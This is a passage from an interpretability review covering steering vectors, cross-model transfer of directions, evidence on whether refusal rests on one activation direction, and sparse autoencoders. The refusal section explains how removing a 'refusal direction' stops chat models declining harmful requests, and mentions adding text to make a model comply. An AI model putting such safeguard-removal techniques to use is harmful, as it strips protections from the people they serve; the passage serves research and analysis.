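For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the average difference in all three models they tested. But when they used the same short texts to find the direction and to steer, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. For truthfulness, the largest gain in the main experiment was 9.6%, just below the 10% threshold they had set. A better formula can therefore sometimes make a vector stronger. But they measured average effects, so their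 results do not show whether fewer inputs would move the wrong way.

Steering vectors can also be trained directly, but this does not guarantee transfer. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that a trained vector transferred best between languages that the model represents similarly, and worked best when the test data resembled the training data.

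A direct test would start with a behaviour that steering vectors control poorly and questions that people have checked for consistency. Researchers would train one vector to shift the behaviour in the intended direction on as many inputs as possible, within a fixed limit on side effects. They would use the same data to train a second method that can choose a different vector for each input. They would test both on new questions, with the answer labels swapped and with free-text answers, so that neither could succeed just by favouring an answer letter.

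If the single vector worked reliably, that would mean a usable direction exists and averaging missed it. If only the flexible method worked, the behaviour could be controlled at that layer, but probably not through one direction. If both failed, the problem could still be the data or the choice of layer. Researchers could estimate how often the search misses an existing direction by first running it on a small model in which they had planted one.

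Even if the flexible method clearly performed better, that would not refute the hypothesis, because a behaviour, like truth, may correspond to several features in the model, as Tan and colleagues suggest. But then the hypothesis would not predict which behaviours people can steer.

### From one model to another

Steering vectors can fail to transfer between two models even if both represent every feature linearly. Suppose model A stores three features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), while model B stores the same features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8). A linear map from A to B that maps the first two directions correctly must leave every vector unchanged, so it maps A's third direction to (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of this vector with B's third direction is −0.28, so adding it in model B would slightly weaken the third feature instead of strengthening it.

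In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) explicitly proposed the extra assumption that if two models are trained on the same data and split text into tokens the same way, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) approximately converts one model's activations into the other's.

They fitted such a map from Google's Gemma-2-2B to the larger Gemma-2-9B, using ten million word pieces of general text for the base models, and used it to transfer vectors for writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French. With the transferred dog vector, the larger model continued an unrelated passage with "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!"

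In a broader test, they steered the large model with its own vectors and with vectors from the small one, and found that its scores on individual questions were highly correlated in the two cases. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the same model was answering the same questions both times. Its scores would be perfectly correlated even if neither vector had any effect.

Bello and colleagues also reported that one model's dictionary of feature directions is close to a linear function of the other's, with a total error of about 114. The smaller model's dictionary has 16,384 directions. If each has length one, as is common, predicting zero for every number would give an error of √16,384, or 128. A linear fit to these directions from random numbers, using 3,584 per direction as in the larger model's dictionary, would give an error of about 113. The reported error is therefore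 no evidence of a relationship unless the directions are much longer than one.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, got mixed results with the same two Gemma models. They trained a map in each direction between the models and encouraged each map to undo the other. Their steering vectors were meant to make a model answer in another European language instead of English. For some languages, the small model's vector steered the large model about as well as the large model's own vector, but for others it hardly worked. Bello and colleagues also mention a study by Narmeen Oozeer and others that found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

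Fitting a map between two models doesn't even require recording activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a linear map fitted to the vectors that two models store for each word they can output. Steering vectors that this map carried from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 to the 8-billion-parameter version mostly had effects similar to the originals.

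All of these experiments stayed within one family of models, where similar geometry is least surprising. Sadeghi and Becker used models from three companies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted each map on 12,800 whole or half sentences from Wikipedia, without any labels for the behaviours they would later test. They carried each steering vector over with the linear part of the map alone. This is the right procedure, because a steering vector is a difference between two activations and the constant cancels out. (Bello and colleagues had added the constant to the vector.)

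The tests covered sentiment and truthfulness for each of the six ordered pairs of models, making 12 combinations. The sentiment measure was how far a vector shifted a model towards positive words after "Overall, the experience was". Vectors carried over from another model had between 44% and 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. Vectors that made a model say it did not know an answer kept between 30% and 79% of their effect on questions where the model had been wrong and uncertain.

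Probes transferred more reliably than steering vectors. They kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance for sentiment and truthfulness, and did better in 11 of the 12 combinations. This comparison is rough because the percentages for probes and steering vectors measure different things. The maps were less accurate on the test material than on Wikipedia sentences, so some of the lost steering effect may be due to the maps, and the models' representations may be more alike than the figures suggest.

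Before the experiments, Sadeghi and Becker decided to call a vector or probe strongly shared if it kept at least 80% of its effect and weakly shared if it kept less than half. They did not predict which category the models would fall into. By these thresholds, nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive. In two, both the probe and the steering vector were strongly shared, and in one only the probe was.

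A stricter approach allows only a rotation between models, which can't stretch or squash the space to improve the fit. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits rotations to one set of concepts and tests them by steering with others, so they can't succeed by memorising the tested concepts. The controls included random directions and rotations fitted to mismatched concepts. The paper concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

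The linear representation hypothesis, combined with the assumption that models have similar geometry, implies that steering vectors should transfer between models. Chen and colleagues and Bello and colleagues stated this expectation when they reported their results, which partly confirm it. A linear map fitted on ordinary text often preserves much of a vector's effect, even between models from different companies, but the amount varies widely. Successful transfers are evidence for both the hypothesis and the assumption. Failures are harder to interpret, because a vector may fail in the second model even if both models have a direction for the behaviour.

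## Whether refusal depends on a single direction

Steering vectors work unreliably for many behaviours, but refusal looked like an exception. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. These requests vary widely in topic and wording, yet in 2024 a single direction seemed to determine whether a model refused them.

If a model represents refusal as one linear feature, removing that feature's direction from the activations should stop the model from refusing. Adding the direction should make the model refuse requests it would normally answer.

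### What people expected before April 2024

The idea of a refusal vector dates from 2023, when *Red teaming language models via activation engineering* reported subtracting one in Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. When asked whether it liked cereal, the model normally explained that an AI has no food preferences, but with the vector subtracted it said that it loved cereal. The post presented the idea and the results together, so it contains no forecast.

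*Refusal mechanisms* (Andy Arditi, December 2023) described a search for the parts of the same model that trigger refusal. The team gave the model pairs of requests such as "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a pie". They copied the outputs of six attention heads from the harmful request to the harmless one and doubled them. The model then refused to explain how to make a pie. Its refusal was still about pies, which suggested that it represented the task separately from whether the task was harmful.

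In the reverse experiment, the team disabled the six heads on a harmful request, but the model still refused. Arditi concluded that other pathways could also trigger refusal. Subtracting the average direction that the heads wrote into the activations did stop the refusal, at least in the example the post gave. Both results make sense if many components write along the same direction, because subtracting it counteracts all of them, including those that still work when the six heads are disabled.

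*Refusal mechanisms* also proposed that the model computes a "harmfulness feature" and refuses whenever it is active. This proposal is the closest thing to a dated forecast, but the team had already found that adding and subtracting worked in this model, had studied only requests about dangerous objects, and did not say what would happen in other models. They spelled out the two expectations in April 2024, alongside their first results from a range of models, so both are implied expectations.

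One reader of the December post expected a more complicated mechanism, suggesting that the six heads might detect six kinds of harmfulness and that the model might add up several such features to decide whether to refuse.

### Both tests in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction that separated its activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, then removed or added that direction while the model ran. In all 13, removing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. According to a reader of the preliminary results, 2–7% of refusals survived removal.

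The preliminary tests used 100 harmful requests in ten categories and 128 harmless ones. The team counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Arditi acknowledged that this measure would count a model that only repeated the word "turtle" as not refusing. The team therefore also had another model judge whether the answers to harmful requests were actually harmful.

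The prediction that removing the direction would stop refusal was much more likely to fail than the prediction that adding it would cause refusal. Disabling attention heads had not stopped refusal, and an earlier refusal vector had changed a model's multiple-choice answers without reliably changing its free-form responses. Arditi called inducing refusal by adding the direction "quite easy in our experience" and did not present it as new.

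The team chose each model's direction from many candidates. In the preliminary version, they considered only how well removing the direction worked, so adding it was a separate test of their choice. In the final paper, they selected for both effects, which makes the success of adding it slightly less informative. They described the work as an existence proof, meaning it showed that such a direction exists but not that they had found the best one.

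Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of other abilities. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 points in all seven models tested. Some of the questions concern stereotypes and conspiracy theories, so declining to endorse a falsehood may overlap with refusing a request. But this overlap cannot explain the whole loss, because Wollschläger and colleagues found other directions that controlled refusal about as well and whose removal lowered scores by 40% less on average. The original direction must therefore have included something not needed to control refusal.

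### Two directions on the same path

The original method subtracts one average activation from another, so it always gives a single direction, however many features distinguish the two sets of requests. Passing both tests does not show that this direction is unique.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, both initially 0. An early layer sets the first to 1 if the request is harmful. A later layer sets the second to 1 if the first is 1, and the model refuses if the second is 1. The table shows what happens when we intervene on either number.

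| Request | Intervention | Final activation | Does the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Harmful | Remove (1, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| Harmful | Remove (0, 1) | (1, 0) | No |
| Harmless | None | (0, 0) | No |
| Harmless | Add (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Harmless | Add (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes |

Both directions pass both tests, although they are perpendicular. The first represents harmfulness and the second represents the decision to refuse. Someone who found only one could correctly say that it controls refusal, but would be wrong to call it the only direction that does. A path with more steps could contain more such directions.

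Arditi and colleagues used the name "refusal direction" for convenience and did not claim to know what their directions represented. They allowed that such a direction might represent harm or danger, or might not represent anything people could interpret.

Real models appear to represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Arditi described a 2023 experiment by Andy Zou and others, who found a direction in Vicuna-13B that distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 90% accuracy. When they added text to the requests to make the model comply, the accuracy stayed at 90%, so the model still represented the requests as harmful while complying with them. This matches the third row of the table.

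According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and others (2025) found a harmfulness direction in the activations for the request itself and a refusal direction in the activations just after it. They intervened on each direction and showed that the two could change separately. This goes against the idea that refusal is a single feature from start to finish.

Arditi did make one forecast about several directions. Another researcher had found two perpendicular vectors that each seemed to suppress refusal, and Arditi predicted that the changes they caused to activations in later layers would be "very similar". In the example above, this would mean that both vectors affect the same later step. No answer to this registered prediction appears to have been published, so the verdict is undecided.

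Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction perpendicular to the original one that also controlled refusal. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. Perpendicular directions can therefore still affect each other, because later layers may combine them. If one direction simply fed into the other, the effect would go only one way. In the example, removing harmfulness also eliminates refusal, but removing refusal leaves harmfulness at 1. The effect went both ways in the real models, so their directions must be connected in a more complicated way.

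### Whole cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for entire regions of directions that control refusal, which they called concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions, as long as none of the weights is negative. The cone built from (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, contains those two directions and all the directions between them.

They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by trying 256 directions from inside it. The weakest of these directions worked less well in cones with more dimensions, especially in smaller models.

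A cone does not rule out a single refusal direction, because a model with only one could also produce a cone. Suppose a model refuses when the two numbers in its activation sum to more than 1.5. A harmful request has the activation (1, 1) and a harmless one has (0, 0). Removing either (1, 0) or (0, 1) from the harmful activation leaves a sum of 1, so the model stops refusing. Adding (2, 0) or (0, 2) to the harmless activation gives a sum of 2, so the model refuses.

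The directions in between work too. For a direction at an angle θ to (1, 0), removal leaves a sum of

1 − sin 2θ,

which is never more than 1 when θ is between 0 and 90 degrees. Adding twice the direction always gives a sum of at least 2. Every direction in the cone therefore passes both tests, even though the decision depends only on the sum, which is to say on the single direction (1, 1). A direction does not have to match the one the model uses. It only has to overlap with it enough to move the sum across the threshold.

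The same reasoning could explain why larger cones work less well. If n perpendicular directions contribute equally to the sum, removing one reduces the sum by only 1/n. With five directions, removing one stops refusal only if the harmful request was already fairly close to the threshold.

But this can't be the whole explanation. In the example, subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one gives (1, 1). The perpendicular direction, (1, −1), has no effect on the sum, so neither removing nor adding it would change the model's decision. Yet Wollschläger and colleagues found a perpendicular direction that did change whether the model refused.

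They also looked for directions that do not affect each other. They call two directions representationally independent if removing one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions, each roughly independent of the original direction and of those found before it. Later ones had weaker effects, though still much stronger than those of random vectors. In the smallest Gemma model, removing several together stopped more refusals than removing one.

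Wollschläger and colleagues concluded that refusal has several independent mechanisms. The combined effect is weak evidence for this, because removing both numbers in the last example also lowers the sum more than removing one. The independence test shows that the directions do not affect each other, but they could still contribute to one later decision.

The search may also have found directions that the model rarely uses. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text alone could make a model express one of their directions less strongly, but they had constructed that text for the purpose, and ordinary requests might not have the same effect. They also acknowledged that they had optimised all their directions to produce the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

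In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) argued that refusal is both multidimensional and nonlinear, and that its form varies between layers and model families. Their evidence came from plotting the activations of six models in a few dimensions. This is less direct than evidence from interventions, because some of the plotting methods distort distances and requests differ in many ways besides whether the model refuses them. A curved pattern in a plot may therefore not be something the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

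### Eleven reasons to say no

Models also decline harmless requests, sometimes because they lack an ability the user asks for or because the question is too incomplete to answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as human.

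In Gemma-2-9B, the refusal directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for unclear or impossible requests.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction in three models. They tested 200 requests, half of which the model had originally refused, so the refusal rate started at 50%. In Gemma, every direction raised the rate to at least 92%, for both harmful and harmless requests. Most directions had a similar effect in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which hardly changed the refusal rate in Qwen.

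The directions mainly changed how the models refused. The one for questions that treat the model as human produced answers stressing that it was not a person, while the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. The similar refusal rates are partly to be expected, because directions that all push the rate close to 100% can't differ much in that rate. But Joad and colleagues found the same overall pattern with weaker additions, although some of the non-safety directions took effect more gradually.

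Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of refused harmful requests that each model stopped refusing.

| Model | Directions from one category | Direction from all 11 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14.1% | 81.1% |

To explain these results, Joad and colleagues propose that each refusal direction has a shared component and a component specific to its category. For example, suppose the shared part s and the parts t₁ and t₂ specific to two categories are perpendicular to one another and have length one. The two refusal directions then point along s + t₁ and s + t₂, and the cosine between them is 0.5.

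Adding either one strengthens s, so either can cause refusal, while t₁ or t₂ influences the wording. But removing the first category's direction from an activation in the second category gives

(s + t₂) − ½(s + t₁) = ½s + t₂ − ½t₁.

Half of the shared part remains, which may be enough for the model to refuse. A direction computed from all the categories is closer to s because the category-specific parts partly average out, so removing it eliminates more of the shared part.

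The cosines alone are weak evidence that the shared part has anything to do with refusal. Joad and colleagues computed most of the directions by comparing refused requests with the same pool of harmless ones. Suppose the average activations for the harmless pool and for two refusal categories are all equally far apart. They then form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions from the harmless average meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5. The shared part could be whatever sets the harmless pool apart. The effects of adding and removing directions are stronger evidence for a shared refusal component.

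It remains uncertain how well removing one category's direction stops refusals in other categories. Removing the general safety direction, the one closest to Arditi's, stopped only 2–14% of refusals in the test summarised above. Yet Joad and colleagues also report that removing it almost eliminated safety refusals, while refusal rates for the non-safety categories stayed at roughly 30–50%. The two tests used different sets of requests, but that may not fully explain the gap. In both tests, some refusals remained after this direction was removed.

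Backup features may be one reason. Joad and colleagues cite Prakash and others, who found refusal features that stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones. A model with such features could keep refusing after losing a direction it normally uses.

Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders. A small set of components was active across the categories, and many others appeared in only one or a few. This fits their explanation but does not establish what the shared components represent. The language model they used to label the components described several of them as detecting harm in one dataset and detecting missing abilities in another.

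Joad and colleagues offered this explanation to reconcile results they already had, so it is an accommodation rather than a prediction. It does lead to the new prediction that a shared direction computed from ten categories should also control refusals in the eleventh. Their combined direction did not test this because it was computed from all eleven.

### Enough for control, but not unique

The prediction that one direction is enough to control refusal held for harmful requests in the open chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Both interventions worked in all 13 models, and the removal test could easily have failed. The prediction held only partly for refusal in the broader sense. Nearly any of the 11 directions can cause refusal, but removing even the combined direction left 13% to 31% of refusals in place.

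The claim that refusal is represented by one direction has failed. The main evidence against it is that harmfulness is represented separately from refusal, and that refusals in one category survive when researchers remove another category's direction. The cones are weaker evidence, since a single direction could produce many of the same results. Every kind of refusal could still depend on one feature at a common final step, but nobody has yet found a direction whose removal stops them all.

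Neither answer is much evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, which allows refusal, like truth, to involve several features. The successful interventions support the hypothesis because they show that directions in a model's activations affect whether it answers.

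## Whether sparse dictionaries recover interpretable features

In the tests described so far, researchers chose a concept such as truth or refusal and then looked for its direction. With sparse dictionaries, an algorithm first breaks a model's activations down into sums of a few directions without using labels, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents.

If activations are sums of feature directions, sparse dictionary learning should find the features. Expecting many of them to make sense to people requires a further assumption, because the linear representation hypothesis is about how networks store features, not which features they have.

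### Three features in two dimensions

Many neurons are hard to interpret, which makes it difficult to find features by examining neurons one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such neurons, because a network that stores more features than it has neurons can't have a separate neuron for each feature.

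Elhage and colleagues studied superposition by training tiny networks to squeeze several features into a few dimensions and then reconstruct them. For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The network sets negative values to zero, so it reads all three features correctly. If A and B are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network detects the right two features, but at half their strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and the activation is (0, 0), so the network detects none of them.

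Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. When the features in the experiments were common, the networks stored only the most important ones, one per dimension. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them.

### What the theory promised

The three directions can be inferred from the activations alone if most inputs contain a single feature, because most activations then lie along three rays from the origin, one in each direction. An algorithm that looks for sparse sums could find all three, whereas principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises data with perpendicular directions, could find at most two.

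Sparsity also settles which features are present once the directions are known. The activation (0.5, 0.87) is A + B, but A, B and C add up to zero, so it is also 2A + 2B + C, or 3A + 3B + 2C. Of the sums without negative strengths, A + B uses the fewest features. (With negative strengths allowed, −C would be shorter still.)

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues described finding the feature directions in a trained network as a relatively standard sparse coding problem. They thought this was possible in toy models. For serious networks, "let alone modern large language models", they wrote that this approach and its alternatives "begin to look very difficult", though they gave no probabilities. One obstacle was that the algorithm might have to process billions of activations with millions of numbers each. Another was that nobody knew how many features to look for.

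The online version of the paper now says that "the situation seems quite optimistic", but that passage was written after the original forecast, since it cites a successful December 2022 experiment on artificial data.

One alternative to sparse dictionaries was to train models without superposition, so that each feature would have its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues expected this to be possible in real networks, but probably with much worse performance. Bricken and colleagues later reported removing superposition, but found that the neurons were still hard to interpret.

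They explained why with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron comes on for one context, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron comes on for two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two contexts, so a neuron that responds to more than one context is not proof of superposition. Researchers were right to expect that they could remove superposition, but removing it did not bring the benefit they had hoped for.

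### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The first, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a strength for every entry i in the dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

This is a linear probe with a cutoff, so most strengths can be exactly zero. The second part is the dictionary itself, which holds a direction dᵢ for each entry. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation as

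x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all the weights and directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much it matters. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each strength by the length of its direction because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

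The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with strength s, which the autoencoder estimates as f. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. The estimate is therefore too low by λ/2, and it is zero for any feature weaker than λ/2. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest entries instead.

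Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model could not access. But simplicity also limits what the encoder can recover. In the triangle, no encoder of this form correctly recovers both each feature alone and every pair. To give A the same strength whether or not B or C is also present, the encoder's weights for A would have to be perpendicular to both B and C. In two dimensions, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and with those weights the output for A would not depend on the input. Garg and colleagues showed that their limit on linear probes hardly changes if the probes also have a constant and a cutoff, as this encoder does.

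### Ratings against neurons

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, focusing on a dictionary with 4,096 entries. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from across each one's range of activation strengths, because many neurons look coherent when judged only by the texts that activate them most.

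The team considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so Jermyn couldn't even guess what the typical neuron represented. However, he was the only rater, and the sample covered just 162 features and neurons. The team also left out 460 entries that never or almost never fired, out of 4,096 in the dictionary.

To rate more features, "Towards Monosemanticity" used Anthropic's language model Claude to write an explanation of each one from examples, then to predict from the explanation how strongly the feature would fire on new text. Claude's predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which words a feature would make the model more likely to write next, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This second test is more informative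 about the model, because the autoencoder receives no information about what happens after the layer it is trained on.

One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature fired, and 98% of the places where it fired strongly. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only in one of them.

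Hoagy Cunningham and others had investigated the method independently, and Bricken and colleagues cite work that found interpretable features in models with more layers. It was still unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial model, so Templeton and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries for its middle layer. In an automated comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, the features were again clearly more interpretable.

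Some features were much more abstract. One fired on mistakes in three programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the team forced it to a high value on correct code, Claude produced an error message. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on descriptions of the bridge in Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text. When the team set that feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude described itself as the bridge.

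### What a label leaves out

A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" suggests both that the feature fires only when the bridge comes up and that it fires whenever the bridge comes up. Anthropic's researchers define specificity as the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires (statisticians usually call this precision), and sensitivity as the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present. If 50 out of 1,000 passages are about brains, and a feature fires on ten passages, nine of which are about brains, its specificity is 90% but its sensitivity is only 18% (nine out of 50).

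Most of the early evidence concerned specificity, which is easier to measure because researchers can read the passages on which a feature fires. In July 2024, Anthropic published a test of sensitivity for some of the features that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted. Claude rated how relevant each concept was to each of 160,000 short passages. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to test, which left brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions.

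The three features mostly failed to fire on passages where their concept was present, even when both Claude and human spot-checkers judged it highly relevant. The brain science feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about nerve fibres regrowing in the central nervous system, and the tourist attraction feature did not fire on a passage about Angkor Wat. Other features in the dictionary were more sensitive, but some of these were less specific or had no clear meaning.

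The researchers found other features that covered some of the missed passages, such as one that fired near the word "brain", so a family of features might together represent brain science. But they could not explain all the clear cases this way. In August, Anthropic described the same problem more simply. A "flower" feature might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another, which means either the feature or its label is imprecise.

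A feature that ignores most instances of its concept could easily have received an excellent rating in the earlier tests. Bricken and colleagues' automated test used 60 short passages per feature, half of them chosen from text on which the feature fired and the other half chosen at random. If a concept appears in one passage in a thousand, there is only about a 3% chance that 30 random passages will include it even once.

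### Splitting, absorption and missing features

The entries also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in a dictionary with 512 entries. With 4,096 entries, they found three. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third, which puzzled the team at first, responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

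Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suggest that the model has clusters of similar features and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with one entry. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it is an accommodation. The explanation is plausible, and the base64 finding shows that splitting can reveal real distinctions. But splitting also means that the number of features listed is partly the researcher's choice.

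A related fault, feature absorption, can produce low sensitivity even if the hypothesis is exactly right. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the method's known problems, using a name from work by David Chanin and others. The penalty in the loss can cause it. Suppose a model has a direction g for bridges and a perpendicular direction s for the Golden Gate, both of length one. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge has the activation g + s. Reconstructing this from the two true features requires both at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ, while a single dictionary entry along g + s can do it at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

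Both dictionaries can reconstruct the activation, so training favours the second as long as the Golden Gate never appears without a bridge. The dictionary's general "bridge" entry then fires on every bridge except the Golden Gate. Because it fires only on bridges, someone who reads only the passages on which it fires will never notice the exception.

Other concepts have no entry at all. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. A concept had about an even chance of having its own entry if its frequency in the training text was roughly one divided by the number of entries that ever fired. In the largest dictionary, about 12 million of the 34 million entries fired. If this pattern holds, a dictionary would need about a billion entries that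 fire to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion words.

Olah made a similar estimate in Anthropic's July update. A dictionary with 13 million features had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Most would be so rare that researchers might never find them, and Olah compared them to dark matter.

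The estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature, but Templeton and colleagues point out that a model could identify New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". So the lack of a dictionary entry for a concept doesn't prove that the dictionary has missed a feature. The borough result is still hard to dismiss, because each missing borough would need such a combination, and nobody has shown that these combinations exist.

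### Repeating the search

If activations have one correct sparse decomposition and the algorithm finds it, a second run should find the same features. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their small model from different random starting points and made a dictionary for each. They matched every feature in the first dictionary with the feature in the second that fired on the most similar text. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The comparison somewhat favours the features, since each had 4,096 possible partners and each neuron had only 512.

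Later work was less encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, found that autoencoders differing only in their random initialization learned different sets of features. Feature splitting may explain some of the differences, because two runs can divide the same broad concept in different ways. But a dictionary that changes with the initialization can't be a complete list of the model's features, even if every feature in it is meaningful.

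Even perfect agreement between two dictionaries would not show that the features belong to the model, because the agreement could come from patterns in the text that the models process.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A dictionary's features might reflect what the model learned or only patterns in the text. Comparing the model with a network that has random weights can distinguish the two, because that network processes the same text but has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their small model and trained a dictionary on its activations. Many of the dictionary's features fired on a single word, such as "span" or "nature". They couldn't make much sense of the rest, and concluded that training had given the original model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

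In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the comparison on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. A language model then explained 100 features from each dictionary and used each explanation to judge whether the feature had fired on the marked words in new examples.

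For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, consistent with what Bricken and colleagues had seen.

A random network can get a high score because each word still enters it as the same vector every time. The random layers scramble that vector in roughly the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for the word. "Fires on the word *span*" is then an almost perfect explanation, and the automated test scores it as highly as an equally accurate explanation of something abstract. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations look sparser than the input, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

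They did find that in later layers, the trained models' features responded to a wider range of words, while the random models' features mostly responded to only one or a few. They explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. But a high average rating is weak evidence that a model has learned to represent concepts as directions, because a network that has learned no concepts can also get one. A feature for programming errors that also changes what the model writes is much better evidence.

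### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary's directions were random and fixed. In another, training could move them, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could change only the cutoffs and the dictionary. The main tests used Gemma-2-2B.

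| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If partly random dictionaries score almost as well, these scores can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's features. The automated ratings are especially poor evidence about directions because they test when an entry fires, which depends on the encoder. An entry could therefore fire on a meaningful set of texts even if its direction in the dictionary were random.

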